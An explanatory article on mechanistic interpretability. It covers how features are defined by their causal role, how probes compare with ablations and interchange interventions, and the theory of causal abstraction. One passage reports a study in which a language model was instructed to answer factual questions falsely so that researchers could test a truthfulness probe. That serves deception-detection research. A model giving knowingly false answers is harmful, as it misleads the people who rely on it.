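# Defining neural network features by their causal role in computation

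## Background: information a network contains and information it uses

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training adjusts these calculations automatically until the outputs are good, so researchers then have to find out what the intermediate numbers stand for. The field that studies this is called mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers explain a network's internal states by dividing them into units, which they usually call features.

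In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list the nature of features among the field's most significant unanswered questions and describe satisfying formal definitions as elusive. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers apply the word "feature" to single neurons, to directions in a network's internal space and to the nodes of circuits, which are subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour. Under one group of proposals, a pattern inside the network is a feature if later steps of the computation use it.

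The word also blurs the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, defines the vehicle as something inside the network and the content as the thing in the world that the vehicle stands for. For example, a direction in the activations can be a vehicle whose content is a dog's head. The proposals about later computation concern vehicles, but explaining what a vehicle is for also involves its content.

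### Layers, directions and weights

A network computes in stages, called layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. It helps to treat this list as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Two numbers, for example, locate a point on a sheet of paper. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the small language models that Li and Subramani (2026) used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each layer produces 2,304 numbers for each word or piece of a word.

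Each entry in the list belongs to one neuron. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write a direction as a weighted sum of neurons. A single neuron is also a direction, one that runs along an axis, but it often makes a poor unit because the same neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A slanted direction, which combines several neurons, can sometimes pick out one of these categories when no single neuron does. Many researchers suspect that networks hold more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own slanted direction, a conjecture called superposition.

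Weights are the numbers that connect one layer's activations to the next layer's. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterward. If the activations are (2, 5) and the weights are (3, 0), the next layer multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results to get 3·2 + 0·5 = 6. The weights pick out a direction, and the sum measures how far the activations extend along it. When researchers say that a later layer "reads" a direction, they mean only this operation. "Writing" does the reverse, turning a single number into a step along some direction. A layer's downstream computation is everything the network computes after that layer, including its output.

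In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, components read from and write to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that the stream at any layer equals the vector for the input word plus everything the network's components have added so far. Each contribution stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, whether or not anything still reads it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) concludes that this persistence makes the stream a convenient place to look for information but also makes the presence of information a poor guide to its function.

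### Observing activations

The standard tool for finding out what information activations contain is the probe, a separate and usually simple classifier. Researchers collect activations on many inputs, label each input with a property, such as whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the property is decodable.

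A flexible enough probe can score well by computing the property itself, so a high score needs a check. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels and comparing the scores, which Barez and colleagues recommend as standard practice. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, and most of its success may reflect its own capacity. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple for the form the information takes. Even a perfectly accurate, highly selective probe establishes only a relation between the activations and a label. The test doesn't involve the rest of the network, which is why Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses about causes.

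A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The standard training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and a small number of active directions, but has no term for how later layers use those directions.

### Changing activations

Researchers interfere with a network to learn what information it uses. In an ablation, they remove a part of the network by overwriting its contribution, then measure how much worse the output gets. They may overwrite the contribution with zero (zero ablation), its average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes all three as total ablations, unlike adding random noise, which removes only some of a part's contribution.

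Zero is the simplest replacement value and the hardest to defend. It isn't neutral for a neuron whose activation is normally around 4. As Mueller and colleagues point out, zero can fall outside the range that the rest of the network ordinarily receives, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the lost information.

Li and Subramani measured how much this choice matters. They selected the components that seemed responsible for each of six tasks in five language models, and ablated them once with zeros and once with means. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the large building blocks of a transformer, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For sets of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were selected. The necessity of such a set is the accuracy lost beyond the loss from ablating a random set of the same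 size, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. In one Llama model, the measured necessity was 0.49 with zeros and 0.36 with means. Their conclusions held with either method, but a single necessity score means little unless one knows which replacement produced it.

Damage from an ablation indicates that the network used something in the component, but not what it used. To find out, researchers swap activations between runs on two chosen inputs. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model completes "the capital of France is". Researchers replace a component's activations in that run with those from a run on "the capital of Italy is", then check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Resample ablation uses the same manipulation, but here the researcher picks the second input for a reason and predicts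 a particular new answer. The method cannot detect information the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

### A network with two numbers

Suppose a network receives ticket orders and outputs the price, at 3 euros a ticket. One layer has two activations: h1, the number of tickets, and h2, the day of the month. The next layer computes the output as y = 3·h1 + 0·h2.

Order A asks for two tickets for the 5th, so the layer holds (2, 5) and the price is 6. Order B asks for four tickets for the 1st, which gives (4, 1) and a price of 12. A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers the number of tickets without error, and a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the day just as well. By the standard of decodability the two numbers are on a par. The interventions separate them:

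| Change made while the network processes order A | Price if the change is to h1 | Price if the change is to h2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 6 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 6 |
| Mean ablation (average of A and B) | 9 | 6 |
| Value from order B | 12 | 6 |

Every entry in the middle column is the right price for the number of tickets the researcher put in. A network uses information when changing that information inside the network changes downstream computation in the way one would predict from its content. h1 passes this test, but h2 fails it because no change to h2 has any effect.

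The clause about content excludes some quantities even though a probe can decode them and intervening on them can change the output. One example is h1 + h2, "tickets plus day", which is measured along a slanted direction. A probe recovers it perfectly, as 7 for order A and 5 for order B. Moving the activations along this direction from (2, 5) to (3, 6) raises the sum by two and the price from 6 to 9. Moving them from (2, 5) to (2, 7) also raises the sum by two, but the price stays at 6. The network therefore does not use "tickets plus day", because the effect of intervening on it depends on something other than its value.

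The two kinds of test can also give different results in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. A probe could recover the count from some final-layer states, but swapping those states no longer affected the prediction. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it.

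h2 is a feature if the term covers any pattern an observer can read, but not if later layers must read the pattern too. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. A reader's comment on the philosopher's essay distinguishes features by how researchers find them, either through local statistics or through the features' impact on the entire computation.

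### Three kinds of definition

Some researchers start from a hypothesis about the algorithm. They write a simple causal model with named variables, such as "count the tickets, then multiply by three", and look for the part of the network's state that plays each variable's role. Each such part is a feature. They test the match with an interchange intervention, which swaps internal states and compares the result with the causal model's prediction. Putting order B's h1 into order A should give 12, and it does. The causal model has no variable for the day, so h2 does not count as a feature.

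Others use no hypothesis and measure how strongly later layers respond to a small push in each direction. A push of 0.1 along h1 changes the price by 0.3, while a push along h2 doesn't change it. On this view, features lie along the directions that downstream computation is sensitive to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that, in the models it examines, this sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, which vary with context. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) calls the high-impact directions "live" and the rest "quiet", but cautions that a quiet direction may still carry meaning.

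A third approach defines features through the network's weights. A network's parameters and architecture together implement its mechanisms. Activations pass through these mechanisms but, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, are not mechanisms themselves. A mechanism here is a part of the computation, identified in the weights, that the network needs on some inputs and not on others. A feature is whatever such a part reads or writes. In the ticket network, the weight of 3 on h1 is a mechanism, but the weight of 0 on h2 is not. In larger networks, researchers have to search for these parts using parameter decomposition methods, which write the weights as a sum of simple pieces.

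### Two difficulties

All three kinds of definition can be criticized as circular. This is easy to miss in the ticket example, because the next step after (h1, h2) is a price, which needs no further definition. In a deep network, the next step is usually another layer of activations, and describing the effect on that layer requires units for that layer too.

The charge takes a different form in each case. With causal variables, the researcher chooses the variables and then searches for states that behave like them, so a success may be partly due to the search. Sensitivity depends less on a hypothesis, but it may not pick out individual features. If the next layer computed h1 + h2 and h1 − h2, its total response to a push of a given size would be the same in every direction, so no direction would stand out as a feature. With weights, a piece counts as a mechanism because it affects the output,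 and a direction counts as a feature because a mechanism reads it, so the definition may depend entirely on how the weights are divided into pieces.

The other difficulty is that representations can be redundant or unused. If the ticket network had a third activation, h3, that duplicated the number of tickets, and the price were three times the larger of h1 and h3, zero-ablating either one alone would leave order A at 6 euros. The price would fall to 0 only if both were ablated. Someone who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Barez and colleagues warn against this inference, and Hu and colleagues cite a related complication in language models, where later components partly compensate for the removal of an attention head.

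The duplicate is a difficult case for all three definitions. Copying h1 from order B into order A raises the price to 12, but copying h1 from A into B leaves it at 12, so the result depends on the direction of the swap. Increasing h1 slightly raises the price, but decreasing it slightly has no effect. If we look at the weights instead, the network works with either of the two connections removed but not with both removed, and its behaviour on these orders doesn't determine which one to call the mechanism.

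Unused representations raise the opposite worry, that defining features by their effects excludes too much. An auditor who wants to know whether a network holds sensitive information has good reason to care about h2, even if the next layer doesn't use it. A finding that a representation is unused also applies only to the inputs tested. A different network that adds a surcharge for any day after the 24th would produce exactly the same table for orders A and B.

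## Experiments that compare what can be decoded with what is used

In the ticket network, the zero weight on h2 shows that the network doesn't use the day. Trained networks rarely contain such an obvious zero. Researchers studying language models often took a high probe score as a sign that the model used the property, and two papers from 2020 tested that assumption.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They made verb tense useless for the task by keeping only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They then trained a probe to recover tense from the networks' sentence vectors, using separate sentences in both tenses. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary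 data and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the word embeddings, the ready-made word vectors that the network started with. When an ordinarily trained network started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information about a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how well it still predicted words. To delete the information, they trained a linear probe for the property, set the activations' components along the probe's directions to zero, and repeated these steps until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

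With the target word visible in the input, BERT normally predicted it correctly 94 per cent of the time. Deleting information about fine-grained parts of speech cut this to 12 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56 per cent. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, yet deleting this information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, to 94.2 per cent. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them at the point of deletion. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much deletion harmed word prediction, although six is too few to establish much about a correlation.

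Later work changed the positive results more than the null one. Deleting grammatical relations had meant removing 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which leaves little other information intact. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. For grammatical relations, it removed 41 directions, compared with 779 in the paper's rerun of the original method.

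| Information deleted | Original method: accuracy after deletion | Same number of random directions | Mean projection: accuracy after deletion | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two of the three cases, so the damage was not evidence that BERT used the property. With mean projection, the losses were far smaller, but one can attribute them to the deleted information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest the result for phrase boundaries because they lacked the data.

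Neuroscientists cannot delete a direction from a person's brain activity in this way, so they have looked for links with behaviour instead. Hu and colleagues cite as a precedent a brain-imaging study by Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. Fifteen people were scanned while they looked at pictures of 92 objects. A classifier could tell animate from inanimate objects at 11,745 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. If the brain relies on the same information, people should be quicker to categorise objects that lie further from the classifier's boundary. This held at 6,410 voxels, and only for the animate objects. Grootswagers and colleagues add that the correlation does not imply a causal link. The philosophical paper *Decoding the Brain* explains why: a region may carry information that correlates with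 what the brain uses without being the source the brain uses.

### Vision transformers that count

Amnesic probing relies on a probe to find what to delete, so it cannot uncover information that the network uses but probes decode poorly. Swapping whole states between runs can reveal such information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* combined swaps with probes in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count one to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did without error.

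A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one with a vector called a token. It also has a CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image for the final classifier. The researchers ran the network on an image with a square and a rectangle, for which it outputs 2, and on a copy without the rectangle, for which it outputs 1. They then copied single tokens from one run to the other, one layer at a time.

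Copying the rectangle's token into the empty space changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers, while the network was still processing each patch locally. The square is identical in both images, yet moving its middle-layer token from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the opposite swap changed it from 2 to 1. By then, the square's token must have held information about the rest of the image. But linear probes for the total count did poorly on object tokens in these layers. They passed 90 per cent accuracy only in the final layers, where swapping the tokens no longer had any effect.

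The CLS token showed a similar lag. Probes recovered the count from it with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in layers near the end. The authors tentatively suggest that attention, which moves information between tokens, is still writing to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later contributions outweigh the swapped value. *Encoded Early, Used Late* reports the same order in language models, where information about a conversation partner's expertise is present in the activations before it affects the output.

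The architecture partly explains why the final object tokens are inert. The classifier in a standard vision transformer reads only the CLS token, so nothing in an object token can reach the output after the last attention step. But the experiment shows that swaps stop working several layers earlier. In one four-object test, they had an effect in layers 6 to 8, counting from 0, and none in layers 9 to 11.

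In the middle layers, "poorly decodable" describes the total count, which may not be what the object tokens contribute. When the researchers copied the rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 and never reached 3. If an intervention should have the effect its content predicts, this result means that the object tokens hold something that raises the count rather than a usable total. No one trained a probe for that something. Twenty image pairs gave the same general pattern, but all the tests used one trained network.

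A feature that a network uses can be overlooked because it is weakly decodable, but also because it accounts for little of the variance in the activations. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks that learned an easy and a hard feature, and whose last layer used each for a yes-or-no classification. In the input to that layer, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Any method that ranks features by their prominence in the activations would put the hard one far down the list, even though it is just as necessary for what the network does.

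### Arithmetic with a known formula

The counting study leaves open which intermediate variables the network ought to compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task for which a formula supplies the candidates. A transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The answer is

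⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

that is, divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 6.25, which rounds down to 6, and the answer is 6. An obvious guess is that the network computes B^D, then the quotient, then the rounded quotient. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random starts, and on combinations of numbers and bases that they had kept out of training, average accuracy was 99.83 per cent.

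Linear probes supported the guess. At the position in the prompt where D appears, they recovered B^D almost perfectly (R² = 1.00, where R² is the share of variation a prediction accounts for) and both versions of the quotient nearly as well (0.96). Linear formulas that predicted these quantities directly from N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50. But probes also did well on the same networks before training, in some cases almost as well as afterwards, because the random weights already mixed the inputs in ways that a linear probe could use.

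Darade and Thorat intervened on attention to find out what the network uses. A position in this kind of transformer can read only from earlier positions, and only the output positions come after D in the test prompts. Anything the network stores at D must therefore reach the answer through what the output positions read there. In every layer, the researchers replaced what those positions read at D with what the positions would have read there in a second prompt, the donor. If the outputs read a quotient, a donor with a different N or B should change the answer. The prompts in the table are illustrative, and the percentages are averages over the three networks.

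| What differs in the donor | Example donor for N = 100, B = 16, D = 1 (answer 6) | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | N = 255 (answer 15) | 100% | 0% |
| B | B = 12 (answer 8) | 100% | 0% |
| D | D = 0 (answer 4) | 0% | 99.84% |

From D, the output positions read only which digit to report, and nothing that depends on N or B. The same activations also contain the quotients, but these have no effect on the answer. Blocking the reads gave results consistent with this. Accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent with the reads blocked in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 73 per cent with them blocked only in layers 0 and 1. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention links that could do the task alone. About a fifth of the candidate links were enough for 93.4 per cent accuracy, and in this reduced network information from N, B and D reached the output mostly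 by separate routes.

They found that the quotients at D look like stages of the calculation but aren't. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the formula's steps might still take place there. The quotients may appear at D because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations needed to compute the outputs may also produce similar quantities elsewhere as a by-product.

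Networks often use the variables that can be decoded from their activations. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. The researchers used probes to find directions indicating whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box. The network's top prediction changed in 99 per cent of cases when they altered the activations along these directions to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already there.

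A single probe may draw on both information the model uses and information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer factual true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating these shared features flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. Some gap was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. Still,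 alignment with a successful probe poorly predicted which features affected the answer.

### Ways a representation can go unused

A swap can leave the output unchanged for several reasons. Later components may not read the information, as with h2 in the ticket network, or they may read it and cancel each other's effects. Suppose the ticket network had an extra layer with two values, a = 3·h1 + h2 and b = h2, and computed the price as a − b. For two tickets on the 5th, a is 11, b is 5 and the price is 6. Changing the day to the 1st makes a 7 and b 1, and the price is still 6. The network reads the day twice, but an experiment that changes h2 and measures only the price can't detect this.

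Finer interventions would reveal that a and b cancel each other. One could record a and b after the swap, or give the new day to a while b keeps the old one, which drops the price to 2. Darade and Thorat's swap could not reveal such cancellation because it replaced everything the outputs read at D. If two attention heads read a quotient and cancelled each other, both would have received the donor's value and continued to cancel. Tiwari and colleagues observed partial cancellation. Ablating more of the shared features flipped more answers up to about 96 features, after which the effect shrank because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the opposite way.

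A network may also use the information only on inputs outside the tested set, like the ticket network with a surcharge after the 24th. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) documents such a case in six models that answer questions about images, focusing on images that can be altered with little effect on the models' answers. Probes on each model's image encoder could usually tell the altered versions from the originals, but the models' output changed for only 2 to 11 per cent of the altered versions. On other images from the same collections, the same language component did respond to visual changes. An experimenter who tested only the first group might have concluded that the models never used this information.

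BERT may also use phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 57.3 per cent. The loss from deleting phrase endings is small, but the same deletion caused no loss when the word was visible.

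The choice of output matters as much as the choice of inputs. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined models that reason in writing before they answer. Swapping the state just before the model named a candidate answer usually changed which candidate it named next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no swap. The state clearly affects which candidate the model names next, though a researcher who could decode an answer from it might have inferred that it determined the final answer.

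### Why a null result does not prove disuse

All of these explanations assume that the intervention changed what the experimenter meant to change, which is hard to guarantee when a network stores the same information more than once. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure, only one of which affects the output. A probe needs only one copy and may rely on the unused one. An intervention guided by that probe then alters the unused copy, the output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use grammar.

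Tucker and colleagues found similar redundancy in BERT. In a version trained to answer questions, the first half of each word's activations held an estimated 2.7 nats (a unit of information, like the bit) about the word's place in the sentence structure, and the second half held 2.8. Both halves together also held 2.8, so almost all of this information in one half was also in the other. They therefore trained probes with random parts of the activations hidden, which forces a probe to use every copy of the information. Interventions guided by these probes affected the question-answering model, whereas an earlier method had found no sign that the model used grammatical structure.

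The single-copy problem also weakens one part of the counting study. In the final layers, probes could read the count from background patches as well as objects, so swapping one object token left many other copies in place. Before the last attention step, a swap could therefore have had no effect because those copies remained, rather than because the model didn't use the count.

Even without copies, the direction a probe reads may be a poor one for steering the model. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. At every size, probes could recover the target variables almost perfectly from step 1,000. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding random directions. Xun presents this as evidence against assuming that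 a direction that works for reading a variable also works for changing it, but not as proof that steering is impossible. Where researchers intervene also matters. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, so an effective intervention may have to change all of them at once. Other components may also compensate for a change.

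Stronger interventions reintroduce the problem with the original amnesic probing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a trade-off between completeness (how fully an intervention changes the target property) and selectivity (how well it leaves everything else alone). Because an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, a null result needs evidence that the intervention was complete. It also needs a threshold, fixed in advance, for how small an effect counts as none. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* had no such threshold and declines to conclude that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state.

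The base-digit experiment comes closer to meeting these demands. Its swap covered every layer and did not depend on a probe's choice of direction. The swap changed the answer almost every time when the donor differed in D, so the method could produce an effect. The experiment rules out that the answer depends on the quotient stored at D, but the output positions could still calculate their own quotient.

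## Formal theory: a feature as a variable in a causal model

Darade and Thorat took their candidate variables from a formula and then tested whether the network used them. The theory of causal abstraction turns this procedure into a definition, under which a feature is a part of the network's state that plays the role of a variable in the researcher's algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to neural networks, using a definition Beckers and Halpern had published two years earlier for causal models in general. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to features spread over many neurons.

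### Causal models and interventions

A causal model M has a set of variables V. Each variable X in V has a range of possible values and a mechanism F_X, which is a function that computes the value of X from the values of other variables. The researcher sets the input variables directly.

The usual example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. Two triangles followed by two squares give True, and so do two mismatched pairs. Two triangles followed by a triangle and a square give False. In symbols, the answer is (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), and the obvious algorithm computes it in two steps:

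Y1 = (x1 = x2) and Y2 = (x3 = x4), then Z = (Y1 = Y2).

Other algorithms also work. One of them stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in a single final step. Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so we can't tell from a network's answers alone which of them it follows, if either.

An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value by replacing its mechanism with a constant, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. For the input △△△□, Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so Z is False. If we force Y1 to be False, Z becomes True, even though the input still contains a matching left pair.

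A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are neurons, which take real-number values, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and simple functions that produce each activation. In one sense, then, researchers already know every causal fact about it. They can also measure and set any neuron exactly, which, as Geiger and colleagues point out, nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But they lack a description simple enough to understand.

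The following network is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the equality task. It represents a triangle as 1, a square as 2 and a pentagon as 4. Its first layer has four neurons:

a1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), a2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), b1 = ReLU(x3 − x4), b2 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

ReLU is a common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. The sum p = a1 + a2 is therefore zero if the left pair matches and positive if it doesn't, and q = b1 + b2 does the same for the right pair. Later layers compute the score

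s = |p − q| − 0.9·(p + q).

The network outputs False if the score is positive and True otherwise. The score is positive only when exactly one pair matches, so the output is correct for all 81 possible inputs.

### Matching the algorithm to the network

To compare the two models, a researcher needs an alignment, which assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm and puts any remaining neurons in a leftover group. The alignment also includes a translation rule, τ, that converts the activations in each variable's group into a value of that variable. Here a1 and a2 are assigned to Y1. The activations (0, 0) translate to True, and every other pair that the network produces translates to False. Likewise, b1 and b2 are assigned to Y2. The neurons that compute the score from the first layer go in the leftover group.

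The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. In symbols, for every input x and every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

When this holds, the network realises Y1 in neurons a1 and a2. They take the values that Y1 should take, and changing them affects later computation as changing Y1 would. Answering ordinary inputs correctly is the special case where the only intervention is supplying the input.

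An alignment simplifies the network by dropping the leftover neurons, combining neurons into groups, and treating different activations as the same value. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 3) both become False, although they come from different mismatched pairs. *Causal Abstraction* proves that these three operations are enough to construct any alignment.

The translation rule is usually obvious for inputs and outputs. For groups in the middle, the researcher stipulates it by assigning a group's activations on each input the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations in the group but different values of the variable, no consistent rule exists and the alignment fails. Otherwise, the stipulation fixes what the activations are supposed to mean, but the effect of moving them into another run still depends on the network. This partly answers the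 objection that the rule assumes what the researcher wants to prove.

Such a rule covers only activations that some input produces, so researchers test it with interchange interventions, which replace activations with values from real runs. *Causal Abstraction* contrasts this with steering a model by adding an arbitrary vector, which can control the output without showing how the network normally produces it.

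### Testing the equality algorithm

The base is the input the network runs on, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement values. Geiger and colleagues use △△△□ as the base and □△△△ as the source. The left pair matches in the base but not in the source, so taking Y1 from the source changes it from True to False, while Y2 keeps its base value of False. The two values are now equal, so the answer should change to True.

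| Run | a1, a2 | b1, b2 | Score | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base △△△□ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | False | False |
| Source □△△△ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1 | False | False |
| Base with a1 and a2 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1.8 | True | True |

The network passes this test. It outputs False on both original inputs but True after the swap, so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's output. If the network had still output False after the swap, that single failure would have refuted the hypothesis that it realises Y1 in these two neurons, because the definition covers every swap.

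One successful swap proves little about an alignment. Suppose a researcher had assigned Y1 to a1 alone. Copying a1 from □△△△ still changes the output to True, so this alignment passes the same test. But if the source is △□△△, its left neurons are (0, 1), and copying only a1 replaces a zero with a zero. The network still outputs False, but the algorithm outputs True. This result refutes the alignment with a1 but not the algorithm, which the network follows. A failed swap shows only that the algorithm and the alignment can't both be right.

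A complete test of Y1 on this small task uses every combination of base and source, or 81 × 81 = 6,561 swaps. Testing Y2 takes another 6,561, and swapping both variables at once from two different sources adds 531,441. Real inputs have too many combinations to test them all, so researchers have to test a sample.

Geiger and colleagues constructed a network to add three numbers, and its unused subtotal is a simple counterpart to the unused quotients that Darade and Thorat found. One neuron holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and another holds the total. Only the total affects the output, so swapping the subtotal doesn't change the output.

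### Measuring partial success

Large trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, measure how closely they match by interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For a variable Y and a group of neurons G, it equals the average, over all bases b and sources s, of

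1 if τ(L(b) with G from s) = H(b) with Y from s, and 0 otherwise.

In the equality network, aligning Y1 with both left neurons gives an accuracy of 100 per cent, and aligning it with a1 alone gives 67 per cent. But even a neuron with no effect on the output would get 56 per cent, because in 5 out of 9 cases the left pairs in the base and source inputs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items, so the swap doesn't change the algorithm's answer. To avoid crediting alignments that have no effect, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* reports success rates only for swaps that should change the answer.

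A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still fail some swaps. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes "P and Q", with 1 for True and 0 for False. Its two neurons are

h1 = 0.45·P + 0.05·Q and h2 = 0.05·P + 0.5·Q,

and it answers True if their sum exceeds 1. All four inputs give the right answer. Now take P = 0, Q = 1 as the base and P = 1, Q = 0 as the source. If h1 stands for P, copying it from the source should give True. But the new sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers False. Across all swaps of h1 and h2, its accuracy is 81.25 per cent.

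This example also shows a weakness of swapping. No input produces the combination (0.45, 0.5), even though each number occurs in an ordinary run. A failure could therefore mean that the network has a different internal structure, or that its usual structure works only for combinations that occur naturally. The formal definition counts both as failures.

### Why single neurons can fail

So far, each variable has had its own group of neurons. Training gives a network no reason to keep variables apart in this way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with another network for "P and Q". It rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, so that both neurons depend on both inputs:

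h1 = 0.94·P − 0.34·Q and h2 = 0.34·P + 0.94·Q.

The network outputs True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only when P and Q are both 1. The activations (h1, h2) are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base P = 0, Q = 1 and (0.60, 1.28) for the source P = 1, Q = 1. Copying P from the source should change the output to True, but copying h1 gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False. Using h2 for P instead doesn't help in general, since it also mixes P with Q.

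Describing the same activations along different axes solves the problem. Rotating them back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, y1 = P and y2 = Q. Copying y1 from the source changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating the result forward again produces the activations (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network correctly answers True. The network represents P and Q separately, but along directions slanted relative to the original axes.

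The function that re-expresses the activations is an alignment map. It must be invertible, so that no information is lost and the researcher can return to the network's own coordinates after the swap. If R is the map, h_b the layer's activations on the base and h_s those on the source, the new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹(K·R·h_b + S·R·h_s).

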